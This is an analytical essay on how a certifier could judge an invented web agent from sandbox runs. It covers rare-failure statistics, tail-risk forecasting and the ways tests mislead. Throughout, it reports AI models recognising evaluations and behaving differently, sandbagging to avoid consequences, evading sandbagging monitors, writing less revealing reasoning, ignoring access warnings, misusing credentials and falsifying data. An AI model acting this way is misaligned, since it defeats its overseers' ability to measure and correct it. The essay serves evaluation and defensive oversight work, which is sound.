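An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05. The certifier accepted that risk when it chose a 95% limit. If the developer may keep resubmitting the agent, however, the chance that it passes at least once in ten independent tries is

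1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

This can happen even when the developer is honest. It might fix some small fault after each refusal and believe that it has solved the problem, without changing how the agent handles passwords. If ten developers each submit one agent this bad, the chance that at least one gets a certificate is also 40%.

The certifier could count all the runs together. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, ten batches of 3,000 runs would contain about 30 failures, so one clean batch among them would be weak evidence of safety. But pooling makes sense only if the versions are essentially the same, which the developer will dispute. Alternatively, the certifier could require about 5,300 clean runs per attempt from any developer allowed ten attempts, which would keep the overall chance of passing by luck near 5%.

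Forbidding a second attempt would be simpler but would reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, would fail the 3,000-run test 26% of the time. A longer test of about 4,740 runs that allows one failure is fairer. It would reject that agent only 8% of the time, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would still pass only 5% of the time. The certifier would have to choose this design, like its other criteria, before the first run.

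### Why the true limit is usually higher

The formula treats 3,000 runs as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. In practice, the certifier might write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times on copies of the same imitation websites. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the repeats add no evidence, and the limit is the same as for 30 runs, 9.5%.

For cases in between, survey statisticians use an effective sample size:

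*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 275, and the limit rises to roughly 1.1%. Unfortunately, the certifier can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because every run had the same result. It has to borrow a value from tests in which the agent did fail, or guess.

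There is good evidence that small changes in a prompt can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without adding any tricks to get round a refusal, and estimated how likely several small open models were to answer each version harmfully. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from about one in a million to 19% in Microsoft's Phi-4. A tester who ran the original wording of that request 3,000 times would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

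Repeated runs are still useful for finding an agent's faults in a particular scenario. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The certifier should spread its runs over as many different scenarios as possible to estimate the agent's average failure rate, but it has to run a particular scenario many times to find out whether that one is dangerous. A certifier with a fixed budget can rarely do both.

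The limit also covers only the failures that the monitors detect. If the monitors miss half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.2%.

A bigger problem is that the formula applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the test scenarios. Suppose 1% of the agent's real tasks involve a situation that the certifier never imitated, and the agent misuses a credential in half of them. It would then fail 5,000 times a day, and even 3 million clean sandbox runs would not have revealed the problem. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that the probability of the same bad behaviour varied substantially with the artificial source of prompts they used. They offer their figures for comparing models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

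The agent may also do much better in use than in testing if the certifier deliberately chooses harsher situations than customers would produce. Converting the rate in testing into the rate in use requires knowing how often each harsh situation comes up on the real internet.

### What aviation and driverless cars ran into

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate its reliability with rigorous numbers. The requirements were often near or beyond the limit of what was possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the paper's immediate prompt was a requirement that some systems fail less than once in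 a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from an opinion and updates it with evidence, is no more encouraging. Suppose the certifier starts out treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *k* runs will also be clean is

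(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1).

After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is therefore only about even. At a million tasks a day, the agent would complete those 3,000 in under five minutes, and its chance of a clean first day would be 0.3%.

The developer could fairly object that the certifier shouldn't start from such ignorance, because the developer trained the agent carefully and has years of experience with similar ones. That may be a good reason for optimism, but most of the certifier's confidence would then come from evidence about the training and the earlier agents, which it would need to examine as closely as the test runs.

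Testing the system's parts separately doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose the agent tries to send out a password in one task per 1,000, and its filter misses one password per 1,000. The combined leak rate is one in a million only if the filter does as well on the agent's real attempts as on the passwords in its own test. But the agent may tend to leak passwords in just the odd formats that the filter misses. Checking the combined rate directly takes about 3 million runs. It is easier to collect 3,000 cases in which the agent really did try to send a password and see whether the filter stops them all. This can work well for a filter, but it doesn't help with unauthorised logins unless a second safeguard stands between the agent and the account.

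*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its top safety level. But another part of the standard notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death. Depending on the kind of harm and the comparison, the distance needed is hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets at the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that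 test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. California requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles. By the same calculation, driving those miles without a death would rule out only fatality rates above about 6,000 times the human rate. The miles can reveal more common faults, and California also asks for a safety case.

A software certifier has a large advantage over a car maker because it can run thousands of copies of the agent at once, so three million runs need not take centuries. They do need computing time and, above all, enough distinct scenarios for the runs to count as separate tests.

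### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

So far, each run has counted only as a pass or a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. They define a query's "elicitation probability" as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

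In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Jones and colleagues found that the probability for the worst query rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They give each query a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where *p* is its elicitation probability. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ<sub>*n*</sub> + *b*,

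where ψ<sub>*n*</sub> is the score that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger deployment. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the upper tail settles into a standard shape, and for one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, this line is nearly straight.

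As a made-up example of the forecast, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest 0.01%. The tenth riskiest represents the worst query a tester would expect in a sample of 100. Its −log *p* is 9.2 and the riskiest query's is 6.9, so the value falls by a quarter when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it falls to 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 3.9 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A tester could therefore forecast a serious weakness without having seen a failure.

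Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some of the misses were very large, though, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous error for a certifier, in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries and not just the worst ten, underestimated it in 72%.

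Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast something closer to propensity. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. This is encouraging, but they caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

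The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Users who change tactics after a refusal would break that assumption. The study didn't check any forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, and the forecasts have no error margins. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of queries could change its slope considerably.

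The number of runs required is a further obstacle for the invented agent. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model, which takes a single pass. An agent can misuse a password through countless sequences of commands, so the certifier would have to run each scenario many times. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They then predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half, and were correct 75% of the time.

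### Cheaper estimates and a check against real use

Angell and colleagues reduce that cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe twin that gives harmful answers much more often, sample *k* answers from the twin, and correct for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the real model and the twin, respectively, give that answer. An answer that the twin gives a thousand times as often as the real model therefore has a weight of one thousandth. The estimates matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure a risk of about one in 10,000.

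They also used these estimates to predict the worst risk among queries they had held back, and the predictions were accurate. This is only a mild test of extrapolation. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, 30% for the test and 70% for the imagined deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test and drew on the same requests. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying.

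Eshra and colleagues don't need such access. Their program keeps the prompts that produced the worst behaviour, generates variations on them, and repeats the process, raising the threshold each time. If a tenth of the samples pass each threshold, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they measured how overlong or repetitive answers were. Logging in to a stranger's account has no such gradations, so the certifier would need a sensible scale of near misses. They also claim accuracy only in the range where they could check the result by ordinary sampling.

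Unlike these studies, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts with what happened after a release. The OpenAI study also used a different method. The researchers had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then counted the same kinds in real use after the release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall, but the simulation was better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

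This is the best available evidence that testers can forecast real rates, but only for fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with answers.

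The invented agent's certifier would struggle to use this method, which depends on replaying records of an earlier model doing the same job. The agent has so far worked only on a closed company network, so its developer has no record of it working alone on the open internet.

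## Whether a model behaves the same when it is being tested

Counting clean runs is useful only if the invented agent behaves in the sandbox as it would elsewhere. An agent that can tell it is in a sandbox might leave the administrator's password alone there and use it on a real supplier's website. Extra runs wouldn't expose this because they would also take place in the sandbox.

### What each kind of test assumes

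A capability test assumes only that the model tries. An agent that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can, even if it knew the server was fake. A propensity test also assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which is much harder to check.

Suppose the agent recognises the test in a fraction *r* of its runs. It fails at rate *f*<sub>R</sub> in those runs and at rate *f*<sub>U</sub> in the rest, so the certifier measures

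*r* · *f*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *r*) · *f*<sub>U</sub>.

If the agent seldom suspects that it is being tested when it uses the real internet, its failure rate there will be close to *f*<sub>U</sub>, other things being equal. If it recognises 90% of its sandbox tests, never fails in those and fails in 1% of the others, its failure rate in the sandbox will be 0.1%, about a tenth of its real one. If it behaves worse when it recognises a test, its failure rate will be higher in the sandbox than on the real internet.

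*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem formally. Suppose one agent always asks for a missing login, while another asks only when there is a clue that tends to accompany a test, such as unusually tidy web pages. If that clue is present in every run, the two agents will produce the same logs, and the certifier can't tell them apart however many runs it does. The certifier also couldn't tell from the logs whether the second agent picked up its habit by accident, from practising on test-like tasks, or is pursuing different goals in different settings.

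### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize a test is to show it the record of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from one. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine frontier models, with AUROC scores reaching 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

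Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether a user would act on the output or an evaluator would score it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three closed model families the newest release scored highest. The transcripts and questions differed from those in Needham's study, and both affect the results, so the 0.89 doesn't show that models have improved since then. Giving every model the same questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and differences between the models that wrote the real transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts looked.

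Asking a model whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognise a test once someone raises the possibility. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what the model would notice by itself, but that assumes it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore also counts how often models mention testing unprompted, in their reasoning or their output. This count is a lower limit, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason before answering mention testing less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

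The third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers train a simple classifier, or "probe", to tell whether the activity came from a test prompt or an ordinary one. This method doesn't depend on the model's written output, but it does require access to the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe may detect the format of the prompt rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

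### How often models notice

OpenAI's o3 learned to notice tests while training on hard problems, before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported in September 2025 that the share of alignment test runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, even though the training included no alignment tests. The model never made such remarks in capability tests.

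The newest figures are higher. In the table below, the GPT figures come from OpenAI's system card for Astra. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as reported in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

| Model | Test | What counted as recognition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | A statement in the model's reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% when set to reason for longest |
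| GPT-5.5 | The same | The same | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | The same | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs of recognition, linked to a choice the model made | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | The same | 36% |

The GPT and Claude rows measure different things, so they can't show which company's models are more aware of being tested. Within each test, though, the newer model more often recognised that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models also became more aware, going from almost no awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that the testing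 firm Neo Research examined.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

A model could recognize every test and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. To find out whether recognizing a test changes its behavior, researchers have to keep the task the same and vary whether the model identifies it as a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, did this by adding a sentence to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. On a task designed to tempt the model into a forbidden shortcut, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one task, and the model may also have inferred from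 the sentence what the testers hoped to see.

Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary public benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. This should worry a certifier, because the model's low cheating rate could partly reflect skill at spotting traps.

Older models can also respond to being watched. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that meant setting aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

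Researchers can also use "steering" to make a model more or less inclined to think it is in a test, without changing the prompt. They do this by adding a signal to the model's internal activity. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) used steering in experiments with 500 runs per prompt at each setting. The specific belief that the user was testing the model's abilities predicted that the model would comply with the request.

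A safety improvement can also look bigger than it is if the model recognises the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming before it acted. The share of tests in which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing awareness of their situation might have confounded this result. In separate experiments, recognising a test had affected how often o3 misbehaved.

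Developers publish much more about how often their models recognise tests than about how recognition affects the models' behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The 43% in the table is a partial estimate, since it counts only cases where another model judged that recognition had shaped a real choice. But that judgement is based on interpreting signs rather than on an experiment, and it doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse.

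### When a model acts worse in a test

In a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, OpenAI found the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study. Their test, Respecting Warnings, puts a barrier such as an access-denied message partway through office work, and the model should not try to get round it. They then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

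All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Much of the difference seems to come from wrong guesses about the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it took the test to be about resisting planted malicious instructions, it respected warnings 22.8% of the time. A model looking for planted instructions might mistake the warning for one and ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their tests matched the real cases only approximately.

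A model may also act worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In the AI Security Institute's simulation of supply-chain attacks, Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute considers the attacks much weaker evidence of how Astra would act in real situations if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake.

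However, the institute also notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on a real website earlier in the year. An agent that behaves badly whenever it believes a situation is simulated is therefore dangerous if it often mistakes real situations for simulated ones. The certifier could test for this by checking how often the agent describes real websites as fake.

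*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests another reason for bad behaviour in tests: a model may be acting out the misconduct it thinks researchers want to find. In one open model, steering towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a model's motives from its misconduct in tests, though it doesn't establish that the misconduct in other tests was a performance.

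Because the bias can run in either direction, the certifier can't correct for it by marking every agent down. It has to find out whether recognizing the test raises or lowers each agent's score.

### Sandbagging

A capability test assumes that the model is trying, which is false if the model is sandbagging. This matters most when approval depends on the agent being unable to do something dangerous, because the agent's true ability could exceed its score by more than an ordinary safety margin allows for.

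Models have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in tests that gave them a reason to. In one test that OpenAI describes, a model answers questions after learning that a high score would have a bad consequence, such as losing the ability being tested and not being deployed. o3 sandbagged in 1.7% of runs before its safety training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI released it. OpenAI concluded that the model did so at least partly to avoid the consequences, and the behaviour persisted when researchers varied the test. The rate is still fairly low, and because the test gave the model a clear reason to underperform, it is weak evidence of how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

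Sandbagging is getting harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, Astra did so without alerting even monitors built to catch sandbagging. This result doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag without being told to. As OpenAI points out, a monitor with access only to a model's actions can't easily distinguish deliberate failure from genuine failure, so testers rely on the model's written reasoning for evidence of intent.

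A certifier doesn't need direct evidence that an agent is underperforming on purpose if it can bring out the ability the agent is hiding. One way to check is to reverse the incentive. OpenAI also ran its o3 test in a version where a low score would block deployment. If an agent answers the same questions much better in that version, the first score was too low. Another check is the further training done in the last step of elicitation. If the agent's score jumps after training on a handful of worked examples, it probably had the ability already, although training can also teach it something new. The certifier can also compare the sandbox results with the agent's existing work. If an agent regularly repairs servers on the company network but can't repair one in the sandbox, the difference needs explaining.

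None of these checks is certain to catch a model that is underperforming on purpose. Before relying on them, the certifier should try them on models it has trained to underperform, to learn how often they work.

### Tests built from usage records

The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, which works better with real tasks than invented ones. OpenAI simulated internal coding tasks by having Astra take the last turn of 54,218 real conversations, much as Williams and colleagues had done with ChatGPT. Another model simulated the tools, using a reconstruction of the original files.

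OpenAI checked the realism by asking a model to pick the real version out of each pair. It wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning mentioned testing in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. The 9.6% rate is still far below the rates in Apollo's artificial tests.

Astra received fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour (34 against 73). Stated recognition of testing doesn't seem to be the reason, because Astra still received about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned testing. Unstated recognition could still have contributed. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to misbehaviour that OpenAI didn't detect. Astra also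 received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is what the invented agent's certifier is worried about.

A model can still recognize a test that uses replayed records. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent replies from simulated tools may alert a model, and that newer models may recognize a simulated setting that fooled earlier ones. The earlier part of the conversation is also a problem, because a different model wrote it. When Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations with newly generated ones, the original model still influenced how realistic the conversation seemed about as strongly as before.

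OpenAI also turns real failures into tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, it paused the model's internal use and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI says that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. A certifier should ask for this kind of evidence, although here it comes from the developer that wrote the tests. For the invented agent, the certifier could begin with steps that staff have refused on the company network. These would provide realistic maintenance tasks but wouldn't show how the agent handles the open internet.

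### Limits on how often a model may recognise the test

A certifier could refuse to count a result if the agent recognised the test too often. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track recognition during training and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express. Outside evaluators already do something similar informally. In one test, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give any assessment of another frontier model for the same reason.

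A less drastic rule would count only the runs in which the agent showed no sign of recognizing the test. If the invented agent mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its 3,000 clean runs, the same rate as Astra in Apollo's tests, 1,767 runs would remain, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%. That loss of precision is tolerable, but the calculation is too optimistic because the agent will have recognized some of the remaining tests without saying so. The remaining runs may also come from the easier scenarios, since those with hidden passwords and dead ends are the most likely to look like tests.

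The bigger danger is that a limit on how often a model says it recognizes a test would reward models for not saying so. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has an incentive to falsify a log. Between an early version of o3 and the released model, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. If a developer trained its agent until it met a recognition limit, the certifier would have the same doubt. OpenAI recommends not showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders used in training, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.

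A better requirement would limit how much the agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. The certifier could run each scenario twice, once as written and once with a statement that it is a test, and require similar results. On peralice's figures, Fable 5.2 would fail this check and Fable 5.1 would come close to passing, although Fable 5.1 cheated far more than Fable 5.2 in both versions. The certifier would therefore also need to require good behaviour.

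Telling a model that the situation is real works less predictably. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model built to give a visible signal when it treated a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the prompt was not an evaluation almost eliminated the signal, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

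### Stated reasoning and internal activity

Reading a model's written reasoning has been the easiest way to find out why it did something. If the invented agent leaves the password alone, its reasoning might show whether it respected the limit or suspected a trap. But this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with Sol's, meaning that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from the evidence Astra leaves. Astra's reasoning is usually shorter, sometimes almost empty, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

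Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of a similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can follow such rules may also be able to adjust its reasoning to suit whoever is reading it.

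OpenAI cautions that the findings about monitor evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade, and it found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI still released Astra because it did better in alignment tests, but the company won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

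If an agent writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, a certifier can still treat that as strong evidence that it does. The lack of such a statement was never strong evidence that the agent suspected nothing, and it is now weaker. A new version of the agent that mentions tests less often than the old one might suspect them less often, or it might just be less likely to reveal its suspicions.

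Internal activity should be harder for a model to disguise, and Anthropic already uses it to check whether its models recognize a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and another model then scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6. A certifier could also use steering to suppress this recognition and see whether the agent behaves differently. But strong steering can make a model's output incoherent, so the certifier would need to check that the agent could still do its job.

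Some independent review of these methods has begun. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim the team will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

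### Comparison with deployment records

Hsu and Arnesen's study shows the value of checking a test against real use. Without the Codex records, OpenAI could easily have concluded that its models ignored warnings much more often than they did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records. They are good at showing that a failure is possible, but measuring how common it is requires records of real use.

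Such records aren't available for a first approval, because they don't exist until someone deploys the agent. They also show only what the monitors detected.

The certifier of the invented agent could obtain some records earlier by letting the agent work on the real internet with a person approving each consequential step. It could then compare how often the agent proposes an unauthorised login there and in the sandbox. If the sandbox rate is much lower, the certifier should stop relying on that rate and find out how the agent could tell it was being tested. But the agent would know that someone was checking its proposals on the real internet, so even matching rates wouldn't show what it does when it believes nobody is checking.

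## Differences between the test environment and real use

Recognising a test is only one reason an agent's behaviour might change. The hypothetical agent could mistake the sandbox for the real internet and still fail in real use, because it will meet people, defences and other agents that the certifier never simulated. Singh and colleagues address this by requiring the certifier to list its assumptions and grade the evidence for each.

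### Six assumptions and the weakest-link rule

Their standard form of claim separates what a system did in the sandbox from what it will do in use. The first supports the second only as far as six kinds of assumption justify it:

- Fidelity: which features of real use the environment reproduces, such as delays and error messages.
- Coverage: which events and which kinds of attacker the runs included.
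- Observability: what the monitors could not detect.
- Containment: how much harm the system could do during the runs.
- Transfer: why results from these scenarios should hold in the place of use.
- Governance: who may review the records, and how the records enter the decision.

To turn these into a decision, Singh and colleagues divide the evidence into fifteen narrower dimensions, such as network realism and reproducibility. They grade each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent in relation to a particular claim, and count unknown evidence as absent. The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

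L(D) = min { e(d) : d ∈ Rel(D) }

Here D is the deployment claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate it, and e(d) is the grade of dimension d. Improving any dimension other than the lowest-graded one doesn't strengthen the claim, and if two share the lowest grade, both have to improve. For example, if the invented agent's certifier has no evidence about transfer, going from 3,000 runs to 3 million doesn't strengthen its claim about the internet.

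One of their worked cases closely resembles the invented one. An agent completes most of its tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, and somebody concludes that it can safely use real accounts. With fixed task versions and complete logs, observability and reproducibility can be strong. If the testers left out hidden commands in web pages and actions that can't be undone, the evidence about attacks and real consequences is weak. Nothing shows that the permission controls would hold on real accounts, so support for the whole claim is absent. The testers can still say that the agent completed those tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

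Singh and colleagues graded whole families of sandboxes against deployment claims in each family's field, and none had strong evidence of transfer from simulation to reality. The grades are the researchers' judgements and don't translate into a probability of safety. Even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove that a deployment claim is true.

Two weak pieces of evidence for the same point may together be worth more than either alone, and a developer could object that a minimum ignores this. But a good imitation of login pages can't make up for having tested no hostile ones. The harder problem is deciding which dimensions a claim needs. Singh and colleagues don't allow anyone to drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, so the certifier should draw up the list, rather than the applicant.

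### The strongest claim for the invented agent

Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 clean runs of 30 scenarios in a well-built, sealed sandbox. The developer wants the certifier to state that the agent will take no unauthorised action when it works alone on the internet. It is simplest to grade the six assumptions directly:

| Assumption | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Realistic code sites and login pages, but scripts in place of people | Weak |
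| Coverage | 30 scenarios, with hostile pages that never adapt to the agent | Weak |
| Observability | Complete records of commands, messages and logins | Strong |
| Containment | The sandbox held, but nobody has tested whether the agent's permissions would limit it on real accounts | Absent |
| Transfer | No comparison with unsupervised work on the internet | Absent |
| Governance | Pass criteria fixed in advance, and an independent decision | Strong |

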